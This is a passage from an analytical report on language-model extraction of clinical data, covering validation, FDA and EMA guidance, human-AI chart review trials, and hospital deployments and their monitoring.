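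Sondhi's correction, which customers can apply without the original records, assumes that the recorded events and their dates are right. In a study of progression-free survival, the model extracts those events and dates, so replication remains the better check.

### Replications by other groups

Flatiron, an affiliate of the drug maker Roche, sells its data to drug companies and other researchers. Flatiron Health (2026) states that every dataset extracted with language models goes through VALID, and presents this as a reason for customers to trust the data. Flatiron's staff carried out the prostate studies and led the progression study. None of this makes the results wrong, but the company has little reason to publicize a failed replication, and no outside group seems to have repeated any of these studies.

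Another company, nference, published a less exact match. Its software estimated progression-free survival in metastatic breast cancer by combining progression events from clinical notes and radiology reports with drug orders, visits and deaths. In a check on 100 patients, the median was 22 months with the software and 25 months with manual review (*A Deep Learning–Enabled Workflow to Estimate Real-World Progression-Free Survival*, 2024). If the manual figure is right, the software's figure is 12% too short. A drug company whose own trial measured progression more accurately could then overstate its new drug's benefit by three months if it used the software's figure as the comparison.

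*Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models* reports closer agreement in a test on 160 synthetic patient letters. A model read the letters and also wrote the code for the survival analysis. Its curves were almost indistinguishable from the true ones, with no statistically significant difference (P = 0.99 for overall survival and 0.89 for progression-free survival).

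Those P values are weaker evidence than they seem because the test is designed to compare separate groups of patients. Here both curves describe the same patients, so they would look similar even if the model had made a fair number of mistakes. Synthetic letters are also likely to be tidier than real records, which often contain copied notes and lack some documents.

Clear failures have come from outside medicine. In the literacy trial that Yang and Wang reanalyzed, for example, every language model's scores gave a smaller effect than the human scores. Medicine may have similar failures that no one has looked for. In a systematic review of software that fills clinical registries from medical text, 11 of the 15 studies tested their extractor only on held-out data from the same source (*Using natural language processing to extract information from clinical text*).

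### What the FDA and the EMA ask for

A drug company that wants to use extracted data to support an application in the United States has to convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the data are reliable. The agency explains what it expects in *Real-World Data* (2024), its final guidance on health records and insurance claims. The guidance covers studies of the safety or effectiveness of drugs and biological products; medical devices have separate guidance.

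FDA recommends that companies submit the protocol and statistical analysis plan before they start the study. For each important variable, the protocol should include a conceptual definition (what the company wants to measure, such as progression of prostate cancer) and an operational definition (how the company will find it in the data). The company should also describe the results of validation studies, which may cover treatments, outcomes or patient characteristics that could distort a comparison.

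When FDA assesses the reliability of data, it looks at accuracy, completeness and traceability. A value is traceable if someone can follow it back to its source, for instance through an audit trail. This is much easier if the extractor stores the source passage with every value.

According to *Real-World Data: FDA's final Guidance on the Use of eHRs in Clinical Studies*, a company that uses AI to extract data from text should also specify in its protocol the algorithm's assumptions and parameters, the data used to build it, whether experts supervised its training, and the metrics from its validation. This passage sets no minimum accuracy. It suits a trained classifier better than a prompted language model, because a company that rents a commercial model usually can't find out exactly what went into its training. The list also omits the prompt, although changing the prompt can greatly change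 the model's errors.

*FDA finalizes guidance on RWD from electronic health records* (Al-Faruque, 2024) reports that the final guidance includes recommendations on analyzing how misclassified data could affect a study's results. The guidance leaves the choice of specific correction methods to the company.

FDA's recommendations are not binding. FDA states that "should" in its guidance means recommended but not required, and a company can use another approach if it satisfies the underlying laws and regulations, which are binding. In practice, a company that skips the recommended validation still has to persuade FDA's reviewers in some other way. A university team whose study never goes to FDA can ignore the guidance.

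FDA's second document deals with AI more generally. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is a draft from January of that year. Its examples of relevant uses include processing health records to develop trial endpoints or assess outcomes, which would cover a model that extracts progression dates. It proposes seven steps:

1. Define the question, such as whether a drug delays progression.
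2. Define what the model will do to help answer it, for example extract the dates of progression from clinical notes.
3. Assess the risk that comes with using the model in this way.
4. Plan how to show that its output is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

The amount of checking should match the risk. A model that determines when each patient's cancer progressed without human review would presumably need stronger evidence than one whose answers are all checked by a clinician. The draft excludes AI that makes work more efficient without affecting patient safety or the reliability of a study's results. Software that suggests trial candidates for staff to check might be excluded, and FDA encourages companies that are unsure to ask.

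The draft has even less force than the 2024 guidance because FDA marked it "Not for Implementation". FDA still described it as a draft on its *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* page in mid-2026 and does not appear to have issued a final version since.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has taken a similar position. On January 14, 2026, it and FDA issued ten joint principles for using AI in drug development, which recommend taking a risk-based approach throughout a product's life and following current AI standards (Al-Faruque, 2026, *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*). FDA says companies "can consider" the principles, so they add no new legal duties in the United States or the European Union.

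### Reporting the errors

Journals and researchers have their own checklists for what a paper should disclose, including TRIPOD-LLM for medical studies that use language models. *Large language models enable prognostic stratification of cancer patients* used a model to extract patients' other illnesses and physical condition from clinical notes. It includes a completed TRIPOD-LLM checklist and separate validation results for the extracted values. A completed checklist helps readers find such results but does not make the extraction more accurate. Two older checklists for health data, PALISADE and SUITABILITY, cover transparency and whether data suit their purpose, but Sondhi notes that neither was designed to assess the quality of extracted data.

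The protocol for *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), a study of AI that reads prostate MRI scans together with clinical information, is more specific about what to report. For every extracted variable, the researchers will report how often a model gives the same answer when rerun, how often different models agree, and the F1 score against a human consensus. They will also attribute each disagreement to an ambiguous record, a human annotator's mistake, or the extractor's mistake. Revising the prompt can fix only the extractor's mistakes, and ambiguous records limit the accuracy of any method.

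## Trials of people and AI reviewing records together

People who check an extractor's answers correct some of its errors, accept others, and sometimes overturn answers that were right. They can't correct errors in records they never open. The best evidence comes from two randomized trials of prescreening, the search through patient records for people who might qualify for a clinical trial. One tested whether AI makes staff more accurate, and the other whether it makes them faster.

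### Cancer charts read with and without AI

*Human-AI teaming to improve accuracy and efficiency of eligibility criteria prescreening* (Parikh, Kolla and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 355 patients with lung or colorectal cancer. The software, from Mendel.ai, converted scanned pages to text and then extracted facts with trained models and logical rules. The reviews took place in 2023 and 2024, so the trial doesn't show how staff would work with today's much stronger language models.

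The interim report, *Human-AI teams to improve accuracy and timeliness of oncology trial prescreening* (2024), describes how two research coordinators read charts in blocks of 20, with or without the AI's annotations, and filled in 13 items for each patient. The items covered the type and stage of the cancer, earlier drug treatment, the tumor's response, and biomarkers (features such as gene mutations that help determine which drugs might work). In an interview with Beaney for Clinical Trials Arena, Mendel.ai's chief executive, Karim Galil, said the screen showed the patient's actual record and directed the reader to the relevant passages.

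Two or three clinicians set the reference standard without knowing which charts had been read with AI. An answer counted as correct only if it matched theirs exactly, according to a copy of the trial's registry entry published by Syfrah (2024). This rule probably lowered everyone's scores. Before the trial, the two coordinators agreed on 86% of items.

| | Staff with AI | Staff alone | AI alone |
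|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all 355 patients | 76% | 71% | lower than staff alone |
| Accuracy for biomarkers, all 355 patients | 91% | 81% | |
| Time per chart, all 355 patients | about 37 minutes | about 37 minutes | |
| Accuracy, first 74 patients | 78.7% | 76.7% | 63.5% |
| Median time per chart, first 74 patients | 34.1 minutes | 43.9 minutes | |

Staff working alone made an average of 3.8 errors per 13-item chart, and staff with AI made 3.1, or about one-sixth fewer. The AI helped much more with biomarkers, where the error rate fell by about half, and it also helped with cancer stage.

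The AI made staff less accurate at recording ECOG performance status, a score for how well a patient manages daily activities. Many cancer trials exclude patients with a poor score, so an error here can cause a trial to wrongly admit or reject someone even if the other 12 items are correct.

The interim analysis suggested that AI saved almost ten minutes per chart, but this advantage disappeared in the full trial. Parikh thinks staff spent less time looking for information and more time checking the AI's answers, and that this checking may have kept them from relying on it too much. The early result is still cited. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, for example, describes a randomized comparison in which AI substantially shortened oncology prescreening, which matches the result for the first 74 patients but not for all 355.

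The trial measured how accurately staff filled in the items and did not measure how many patients joined a study. Parikh estimates that the improvement could let a busy cancer center screen 10 to 20 more patients a week (Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials*). Since reviews were no faster, any additional patients would have to come from better decisions about the charts staff already read. Mendel.ai funded the trial but, according to Winship Cancer Institute, had no role in its design, analysis or interpretation.

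### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

Parikh describes two ways staff misjudged the AI. On items where the AI was badly wrong, staff who used it did worse than staff who didn't, which is automation bias. On other items, staff doubted the AI when it was right and did worse than the AI alone. Parikh calls this confirmation bias.

Suppose the AI is right on a share *a* of items. Staff correct a share *c* of its wrong answers and wrongly overturn a share *r* of its right ones. The team's accuracy is then

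*a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

For the first 74 patients, the AI's accuracy alone was 63.5% and the team's was 78.7%. Staff must therefore have corrected at least two fifths of the AI's errors, counting items it left blank as errors. The share is 42% if they never overturned a right answer and 50% if they overturned 5% of the right answers. However, staff could also find answers by reading the chart themselves.

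Careless corrections do more harm when the extractor is more accurate. If the AI were right on 95% of items (*a*), and staff again corrected half of its errors (*c*) and overturned 5% of its right answers (*r*), the team's accuracy would be 92.8%, below the AI's own. Review improves on the AI only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *ar*. At 95% accuracy, staff must be more than 19 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to overturn a right one.

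As staff learned to trust a better system, they would probably overturn fewer of its answers, but they might also catch fewer errors. Galil told Beaney that a system that is consistently wrong is better than one that is sometimes wrong, because people learn how far to trust it. One example was "ER", which can mean "emergency room" or "estrogen receptor". Staff soon learn to check if software always confuses the two, but they may stop checking if it does so only occasionally.

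Teams of clinicians and AI have had mixed results in other areas of medicine too. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 studies. AI generally helped clinicians, but teams outperformed both the clinicians alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed a result to the other.

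### Heart failure patients screened faster

The MAPS-LLM trial, published in *JAMA* in February 2025, used such a handoff at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital system. The researchers searched coded data for adults with heart failure who might qualify for a study of remote care, then randomly assigned 4,476 of them to manual or AI-assisted screening.

In the manual group, staff read the charts. In the other group, a language model system called RECTIFIER answered questions about each patient from the clinical notes, and staff then briefly reviewed the charts of those it flagged as eligible (Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds*). Staff who didn't know how each patient had been screened phoned the eligible patients to invite them to join.

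| | AI-assisted screening | Manual screening |
|---|---|---|
| Patients assigned | 2,242 | 2,234 |
| Judged eligible | 458 (20.4%) | 284 (12.7%) |
| Enrolled | 35 (1.6%) | 19 (0.9%) |

The main outcome was the time until staff determined that a patient was eligible. Patients in the AI group were found eligible at 1.78 times the manual group's rate and enrolled at 1.79 times its rate (HealthDay, *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination*, 2025). About 7% to 8% of eligible patients in each group enrolled, so those found with AI were no less likely to enroll.

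The larger number of eligible patients doesn't mean that RECTIFIER read charts more accurately than people. Blood, one of the trial's leaders, explains in the slides *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Trials* that staff had the same number of screening hours per week for each group. The slides also list eligibility rates by sex: 21.7% of women and 21.6% of men in the manual group, and 20.7% and 21.4% in the AI group. These rates are almost equal, while the overall rates were 12.7% in the manual group and 20.4% in the AI group, probably because the rates by sex include only patients whose charts had been screened.

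If so, about 1,300 of the 2,234 charts in the manual group were screened, compared with more than 2,100 of the 2,242 in the AI group. At the same eligibility rate, the roughly 900 unscreened charts in the manual group would have included about 200 more eligible patients. The AI's advantage would then come almost entirely from screening more charts in the same time. That is a real benefit, because eligible patients are also missed when nobody reads their charts.

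Blood, Unlu and a third senior researcher on the trial hold equity in the company AIwithCare. Blood's slides also list a pending patent on retrieval for medical data.

### The patients RECTIFIER rejected

Neither the hospital's account nor the trial's registry entry describes any check of the patients RECTIFIER rejected. The registry entry (Mass General Brigham's *Manual Versus AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Screening Using Large-Language Models*) mentions only "an abbreviated final review by study staff" after the AI's screening. That review could remove patients who didn't qualify but couldn't recover those RECTIFIER had wrongly excluded, so the trial doesn't give the tool's sensitivity.

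Randomization provides some indirect evidence on whether RECTIFIER missed more eligible patients than staff did. The two groups should contain about the same share of eligible patients, so if RECTIFIER had missed far more, its eligibility rate among screened charts would be clearly lower. The rates were within about one percentage point of each other. But with roughly 1,300 and 2,100 charts, the margin of error on the difference is about three percentage points, and the comparison would not reveal patients whom both methods missed.

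An earlier test gives a more direct estimate. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Enabled Generative Pre-Trained Transformer 4 (GPT-4) Performance* (Unlu, Shin and colleagues, 2024) compared the answers of RECTIFIER and study staff with those of an expert clinician who reviewed the charts without seeing either set. The expert considered 1,162 of the 1,509 patients eligible.

RECTIFIER found 92.3% of the eligible patients and missed about 89, while staff found 90.1% and missed about 115. RECTIFIER's specificity was 93.9%, compared with 83.6% for staff. In one chart, a doctor had written that the patient did not have heart failure because a blood test was normal. Staff accepted the statement, but the test is less reliable in people with obesity, and RECTIFIER correctly identified the patient as having heart failure.

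If RECTIFIER also had a sensitivity of 92.3% in the randomized trial, it would have missed about 38 eligible patients while finding the 458. This is only a rough guess because 77% of the earlier patients were eligible, compared with about a fifth of those screened in the trial.

In the earlier test, Unlu and colleagues normally asked the model 13 separate questions about each patient, at an estimated cost of 10 cents per patient. Combining the questions into two prompts cut the cost to 2 cents but lowered sensitivity to 73.7%. For the 1,509 patients, this would save about $120 and miss about 216 more eligible people.

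In both groups of the randomized trial, the initial search also excluded some patients before anyone read their notes. It required a diagnosis code or a problem list entry, so it missed people whose heart failure was recorded only in free text.

The researchers found no significant differences by race, ethnicity or sex, but the smaller groups had too few patients to rule out large differences. Among Hispanic patients, the eligibility rate was 18.3% with AI and 9.4% with manual screening, a difference that could easily be due to chance with only 123 and 101 patients in the two groups.

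### Sending only uncertain cases to a person

Staff in the cancer trial checked every chart and saved no time. Selective review reduces the work by accepting the extractor's high-confidence results and sending only the other cases to a person.

*AI-assisted workflow enables rapid, high-fidelity breast cancer clinical trial eligibility prescreening* (Rosenthal, Hahesy and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the AI system MSK-MATCH at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer center in New York. The system screened 731 past patients for six breast cancer trials. It resolved 61.9% of cases automatically and sent the other 38.1% to human reviewers, with explanations linked to the source text. The combined workflow was 98.6% accurate, with a sensitivity of 98.4% and a specificity of 98.7%.

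That accuracy covers the cases settled by people as well as those settled by the AI. The workflow got 1.4% of all cases wrong, and the AI settled 61.9% of all cases. The AI's error rate on the cases it settled was therefore at most 2.3%, which is the rate if people made no mistakes on the cases they reviewed.

For the cases sent to people, the explanations cut screening time from 20 minutes to 43 seconds per case. Screening all 731 cases by hand at 20 minutes each would take about 244 hours, compared with a little over three hours with MSK-MATCH. However, 43 seconds isn't long enough to search a patient's documents, about 121 on average, for something the AI left out. The high overall accuracy suggests that such omissions rarely changed the result in this test, but they might do so more often at a hospital with messier records.

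*RadAnnotate* shows in more detail how software can decide which cases are uncertain. Shetty, Goldman and Filkov (2026) trained four copies of a small language model from Alibaba to label phrases in chest X-ray reports. One copy looked for anatomy, and the others looked for findings that were present, absent or uncertain. The system works in four steps:

1. Each model labels phrases and gives each one a confidence score between 0 and 1.
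2. The researchers try different cutoffs on reports with known answers. For each type of phrase, they choose the lowest cutoff that reaches a target level of agreement with the reference labels, or the best-performing cutoff if none reaches the target.
3. For a new report, the software counts how many of the labeled phrases reach their cutoffs.
4. If at least 90% of them do (or 95% under a stricter setting), the software accepts the report. Otherwise an expert reviews it.

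Depending on the settings, the system accepted 55% to 90% of reports without review, with match scores of 0.86 to 0.92. The match score is the number of correct phrases divided by the total number of correct, extra and missing phrases, so at 0.86, 14 of every 100 phrases counted are extra or missing. For an archive of 50,000 reports, experts would read between 5,000 and 22,500 and would not see the errors in the rest.

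### The confident error that nobody sees

Selective review works only if the extractor tends to assign lower confidence to its wrong answers. Otherwise, no person sees the mistake, as with the misread fracture in the first section.

Missed findings are a particular problem for RadAnnotate because its confidence cutoffs apply only to phrases the models have labeled. Suppose a report says "Heart size normal. No effusion. Possible edema." If the models confidently label the first two sentences but overlook the third, the software accepts the report without review. In a test on sentences known to contain the relevant kind of phrase, the models missed 31% of uncertain findings and 20% of findings that were present.

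When an extractor works on whole patient records, it can also give a confident wrong answer because it wasn't given the relevant evidence. RECTIFIER's patients had an average of 120 notes from the past two years, but for each question the software passed only the three most relevant passages to the model. When Unlu and colleagues tried shorter passages during development, the system missed a heart valve replacement in one case and, in another, that a patient had stopped taking a drug for high blood pressure in the lungs. If a model receives only the prescription, nothing in its input shows that the patient stopped taking the drug.

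Repeating a question may not reveal errors. Over five runs, RECTIFIER's answers to each question were at least 99.2% consistent, but it missed almost 8% of the eligible patients in the main test.

A partial remedy is to send a case for review whenever a required fact is missing, regardless of the model's confidence. *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* describes a system for early cancer trials that emails the investigator when required information is missing or unclear. It extracts the answer from the reply and classifies the patient again. This could catch a test result that the extractor missed, if the extractor leaves the field empty instead of entering "no". The researchers tested the system on synthetic cases, which can't show how often that happens in real records.

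### Four ways to divide the reading

In the hypothetical archive of 100,000 reports from the first section, the extractor misses 200 true cases and wrongly flags 1,960 reports. Suppose it also marks 5,000 reports as uncertain, including 1,200 of the false positives and 120 of the missed cases. The table shows which errors each review scheme would catch if reviewers took one minute per report and never made mistakes.

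| What people review | Reports read | Hours | False positives caught | Missed cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 100,000 | 1,667 | 1,960 | 200 |
| Reports marked positive | 3,760 | 63 | 1,960 | 0 |
| Reports marked uncertain | 5,000 | 83 | 1,200 | 120 |
| A random sample | 1,000 | 17 | about 20 | about 2 |

Reviewing every record can catch every error, but it takes as long as reading the archive without an extractor. The cancer trial came closest to this approach, and its staff still got about a quarter of the items wrong.

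Reviewing the positives takes little work when the finding is rare, and it produces a cohort without false positives. The heart failure trial used this approach. Unlu and colleagues recommend a final clinician review before enrollment to reduce the hazards of automated screening. That review protects patients from joining an unsuitable trial but doesn't help patients the software rejected.

Reviewing uncertain cases catches both false positives and misses, but how many it catches depends on how well the confidence scores predict the extractor's mistakes. If the scores were unrelated to those mistakes, the 5,000 uncertain reports would include only about 98 false positives and 10 misses, the same as a random 5,000. Cutoffs chosen at one hospital may not work at another, because an unfamiliar writing style may cause the extractor to make errors without lowering its confidence scores.

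Reviewing a random sample of records corrects very few errors, but it shows how common errors are, including those the model made with high confidence. Of the other three schemes, only reviewing every record does this. A team that finds too many misses can then revise the prompt or lower the cutoff for flagging a report.

Real reviewers make mistakes, which changes the results in the table. If they reviewed all the positives, removing 70% of the false positives and wrongly rejecting 2% of the true cases, the cohort would contain 1,764 true cases and 588 false positives. This means 25% of its members would not have the finding, compared with 52% without any review.

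Teams can combine the schemes. Cleveland Clinic describes a trial search in which AI searched 1,476 patient records and an investigator reviewed every complete, partial and borderline match. Reviewing the partial and borderline matches could recover patients whom the AI would have rejected over one or two criteria. Physicians also checked the AI's answers for a random sample of 100 patients and found 7,409 of 7,700 correct (96.2%). That is an average of about three wrong answers per patient across 77 questions, and one can be enough to exclude someone.

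In the hypothetical archive, a team could review all 3,760 positives and a random 1,000 of the negatives in about 79 hours. Reviewing the positives would give the team a clean cohort, and reviewing the negatives would let it use the method that Tang and colleagues describe to estimate how many cases were missed.

Reviewers should read the sample without first seeing the extractor's answers. If automation bias led them to accept half of the extractor's misses as true negatives, the team would estimate about 100 missed cases instead of 200, and a sensitivity of 95% instead of 90%.

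## Pilots and live systems in hospitals

Hospital reports on extraction tools show whether staff found a tool worth keeping, but they rarely include the number of patients it missed. They also show that a tool's error rate can change after launch and that a correct result may not lead to any action, neither of which a single accuracy test can reveal.

### The registry tool that Nebraska dropped

A cancer registry records facts such as the type and stage of each patient's cancer. In American hospitals, trained registrars copy these facts by hand from pathology reports, radiology reports and other records. Bruce (2026) reported in *The pilot we killed* that Nebraska Medicine, a hospital system in Omaha, tested an AI tool for its registry but dropped the tool after its accuracy peaked at about 80%.

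Nebraska Medicine uses AI widely elsewhere. It has built and uses about 27 AI tools, according to Michael Hasselberg, its chief transformation and digital officer, in Alvarez & Marsal's *Building AI from Within at Nebraska Medicine* (2026). He avoids using generative AI for treatment decisions and prefers to use it for administrative work. If the AI makes a mistake there, "we still have a human in the loop", he told Gamble in *Inside Job*. That person protects patients from errors, but checking takes up some of the time that the tool is supposed to save.

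At 80% accuracy, the time saved depends mostly on how quickly staff can check an answer. Suppose a registrar needs ten minutes to find a value by hand. With the tool, the registrar checks every value and looks up the wrong 20% by hand, which adds an average of two minutes per value. If the tool links each answer to its source and a check takes three minutes, the total is five minutes. But if the registrar has to search the whole record to make sure nothing is missing, a check takes ten minutes and the total is 12, longer than without the tool.

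An accuracy of 80% can also mean either that 80% of values are correct or that 80% of patients have fully correct entries. If each patient has ten values with independent errors, only 11% of patients have a fully correct entry in the first case, while about 98% of values are correct in the second. People who read the same record often disagree, so a tool that matches one registrar 80% of the time may be better than it seems.

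Other registries have kept their tools. BC Cancer's *How AI is rewriting the story of cancer research* describes a system that British Columbia's cancer registry designed in 2021 and piloted for three months in 2022. The registry trained it on two years of data that registrars had validated. Staff trusted the system partly because its developers had built the registry's own coding knowledge into it. *Bridging AI Innovation and Healthcare Needs* (2025), which draws on the same registry's experience, advises teams to start from a clear practical goal instead of technical accuracy alone. One of the registry's tasks is deciding which pathology reports it needs, which is much narrower than filling in a patient's whole entry.

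ORNL, the US national laboratory that developed the extraction software OncoIE, says it has helped cut the time cancer registries need to report pathology results. Emory Healthcare's chief AI officer called the hospital's chart abstraction "very mature" in Becker's Hospital Review's *Health system C-suites ‘knee deep’ in generative AI*. Speed and staff satisfaction are good reasons to keep a tool, but they do not measure how many facts it misses.

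Published accounts probably make extraction look more successful than it is, because hospitals and developers have less reason to publicize failures, and few failures become papers. Hasselberg told Alvarez & Marsal that the University of Rochester's health system, where Hasselberg previously worked, used to spend six months to a year building each language-processing model, and that most of them failed.

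The reasons hospitals give for dropping AI tools may have nothing to do with accuracy. Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in ‘25* mentions a billing tool that was too complex to install and a virtual care guide with fewer than 100 patient users a month. Some hospitals may not know their tools' error rates. UPMC Enterprises' *Validation and Trust* (2026) describes a survey of more than two dozen health system leaders that found significant gaps in how hospitals validate AI and measure its success.

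### Finding patients who need another scan

Parkland Health, a public hospital system in Dallas, uses extraction to help make sure that patients get the follow-up scans radiologists often recommend, for example to see whether a small lung nodule has grown. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, describes a Parkland patient whose primary care doctor never learned of such a recommendation. The patient returned 18 months later with widespread cancer and died within two months.

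Parkland then examined 601 follow-ups due in 330 patients. Without intervention, 42% happened on time, and 17% were overdue and had no scan ordered.

In 2018, Parkland began asking radiologists to insert a standard phrase, or macro, into any report that recommended follow-up. The macro added the patient to a queue for staff to contact. Morton reports in *AI accurately flags follow-up imaging recommendations* that this system worked well at first, but many recommendations never reached the queue.

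In February 2026, researchers at Parkland and its partner, the Parkland Center for Clinical Innovation, described in *NEJM Catalyst* a system they had built to read radiology reports. It uses Meta's Llama 3 70B with a prompt that the team refined on 1,000 randomly chosen imaging orders. The system extracts the recommended scan, its timing and the reason for it with 94% accuracy.

The team tested the system on 10,000 random reports, then ran it for three months in silent mode, meaning it processed new reports as they arrived but nobody acted on its output.

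| | Reports | AI system | Macros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test sample, correctly flagged | 10,000 | 513 | 83 |
| Silent mode, flagged | about 120,000 | 9,600 | 1,145 |

Morton reports an accuracy of 98.7% on the test, or about 130 errors, and a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) above 97%. These figures imply that the system missed at most about 26 follow-up recommendations, for a sensitivity of at least 95%. The remaining 104 to 130 errors were false alarms, so 17% to 20% of the flagged reports did not recommend follow-up. The macros caught at most 16% of the recommendations.

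False alarms matter because staff have to review the flagged reports. The AI system flagged about 105 reports a day in silent mode, compared with 13 for the macros. If staff spent five minutes on each, the AI's list would take 800 hours every three months. A similar program described by UCSF CODEX, which also began after a patient was harmed, employs specially trained nurses, social workers and clinicians who see patients remotely.

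Radiology Business' *Large language model reads radiologists' notes to flag patients for follow-up imaging* attributes an increase in scheduled scans to the Parkland system. The silent run could not have shown this, because it did not affect anyone's care. The researchers say further work must establish whether the flags lead to completed scans or better diagnoses.

Northwestern Medicine in Chicago has used an older kind of language software in routine care since December 2020. Within three minutes of a radiologist signing a report, the software looks for a follow-up recommendation and alerts the doctor who ordered the scan, according to Radiology Business. It screened more than 570,000 studies in 13 months. Domingo, Galal and Huang (2022) explain in *Preventing delayed and missed care by applying artificial intelligence* that the software also notifies the patient and tracks each follow-up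 to completion. The hospital can therefore see what happened to patients the software flagged, but the tracking doesn't cover patients whose recommendations it missed.

### When a missed report harms a patient

If an extractor misses a patient while building a research cohort, that patient's care doesn't change. Any harm comes later, to other people whose doctors rely on a biased result. In a follow-up system, the missed patient may be harmed, because nobody calls about the scan. Even a four-week delay in cancer treatment is associated with higher mortality, according to AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety.

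Parkland reads over 500,000 imaging studies a year. At the test's error rates, the AI system could miss up to about 1,300 follow-up recommendations a year. Doctors would order many of those scans anyway because they read their patients' reports. But if 17% went unordered, as in Parkland's early data, about 220 recommended follow-ups a year would be neither ordered nor on the system's list.

The AI would still be much better than the macros alone, as long as it doesn't weaken the other safeguards. Radiologists who know that software reads every report may stop inserting the macro, and doctors may assume that a patient who isn't on the list needs nothing. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy (2026) names overreliance as a risk of clinical tools that use language models.

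The death at Parkland resulted from a failure of communication, not an extraction error, but either could look the same in a patient's record, as a recommendation that nobody followed. To tell the two apart, a hospital would have to store the extractor's output for every report and check it whenever a follow-up is missed. Similarly, researchers can't correct a published study for extraction errors unless someone rereads the original text.

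### Changes after launch

An extractor that passed its first test can make more errors later, even if the hospital changes nothing about it. If a new report template renames the "Clinical history" section, for example, software that used to skip that section may start counting old illnesses as new findings. A new version of the language model may classify hedged wording differently. A merger or a new screening clinic can bring in patients with different diseases and radiologists who write in a different style.

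The table shows how each change might look in a hospital with 8,000 reports a month. The first row uses the extractor from the first section, and the other rows are invented examples.

| | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged per month | True cases among flagged | Missed per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 2% | 90% | 98% | 301 | 48% | 16 |
| New clinic, more true cases | 4% | 90% | 98% | 442 | 65% | 32 |
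| New template, more false positives | 2% | 90% | 96.2% | 442 | 33% | 16 |
| New model, more misses | 2% | 80% | 98% | 285 | 45% | 32 |

The new clinic and the new template raise the number of flagged reports by the same amount, so monthly totals don't show which one caused a rise. Reading 100 flagged reports would show the cause, because about 65 would be true cases after the new clinic opened and only about 33 after the template changed. Counting flags separately for each template and clinic would also help locate the cause.

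The new model is the most dangerous of the three changes because it is hard to notice. It doubles the share of true cases missed, but the monthly total falls by only 16, well within the normal variation of about ±33. The flagged reports look much the same as before. Random checks of rejected reports would take a long time to reveal the problem, since only about one in 240 is a missed case.

It is easier to test a new model before switching to it. If the hospital keeps 200 reports that are known to contain the finding, an old model that misses 10% of them would miss about 20, and a new one that misses 20% would miss about 40. The hospital can also run both models silently on current reports and have someone read those on which they disagree, though this won't reveal errors that both make. A stored test set can't show how well the extractor handles a new template or new patients, because it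 contains only old reports. For those changes, the hospital needs to label a fresh sample, including some reports that the extractor rejected.

Parkland can also check for misses among reports that contain the macro. Any such report that the AI doesn't flag is probably a miss, and the macros tagged 1,145 reports in three months. If the AI missed 5% of them, staff would find about 57 misses without reading a random sample. The miss rate across all reports could be higher, because a standard phrase is easier to recognize than free text.

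Parkland's figures show why this kind of monitoring is necessary. In the test, the AI flagged at most 6.4% of reports, including false alarms. In silent mode it flagged 8%, a difference too large to be chance, while the share of reports with macros hardly changed. The live reports may have contained more recommendations, perhaps because the mix of scans was different, or the AI may have raised more false alarms. To tell which, someone would have to read a sample of the flagged reports.

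*Bridging AI Innovation and Healthcare Needs* recommends ongoing audits and human validation. Hospitals could also treat a rising error rate as a safety problem before it hurts anyone. According to the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy, 2025 guidance from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI counts degraded performance and near-misses as patient safety events.

### Matches that don't lead to enrollment

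Better extraction may do little for clinical trials if nobody can act on a match. In *Why AI-Based Clinical Trial Matching Has Yet to Solve the Problem*, a 2026 article from ASCO AI in Oncology, Charles Jiang, an oncologist at UT Southwestern Medical Center, argues that matching gets a patient only about 20% of the way into a trial. Jiang bases this figure on impression rather than measurement.

Jiang describes two obstacles. The first is that open trials change constantly as they close groups, open new ones and rewrite their criteria. The second is that even with a match, the oncologist still has to work out what to do next, because each trial has its own rules on biopsies, how long a patient must be off earlier drugs, and how soon tests must take place. Outside academic centers, doctors do this in unpaid time, and because their pay depends on how many patients they see, they lose money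 by doing it.

Arturo Loaiza-Bonilla, an oncologist and co-founder of the matching company Massive Bio, is more optimistic. *Can AI Fix Clinical Trial Access in Oncology?* (Loaiza-Bonilla, 2026) presents a system that can characterize a patient and find matching trials in as little as 17 seconds. The company says it has helped more than 200,000 patients in 17 countries, which isn't the same as enrolling them. Loaiza-Bonilla does agree with Jiang that systems that only send alerts have produced more matches without raising enrollment.

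*TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* disagrees more directly with Jiang. It argues that the main barrier to enrollment is slow and incomplete identification of eligible patients, since 55% to 80% of those found and invited agree to enroll, but fewer than 8% of all eligible cancer patients enroll. In the studies it cites, 20% to 25% of prescreened patients could not be classified because their records were incomplete or ambiguous.

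It also cites a randomized trial with 20,707 patients in which an accurate matching model had no effect on enrollment. Recipients rejected 23.2% of its notifications because the patients lacked clinical features that the trials required. Better extraction might have prevented some of those rejections. But more than three quarters of the notifications were not rejected for that reason, so poor matching alone can't easily explain the lack of effect.

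When scans showing cancer growth took 48 hours to process, 20% of patients had already started another treatment before anyone received the trial notification. Faster extraction would shorten the wait only if someone was ready to contact the patient.

Enrollment rose in the heart failure trial at Mass General Brigham, where staff phoned eligible patients about a study of remote care. Such a study is probably easier to join than a cancer drug trial with biopsies and strict timing. The increase fits Jiang's argument that a match is useful when someone has the time and instructions to act on it.

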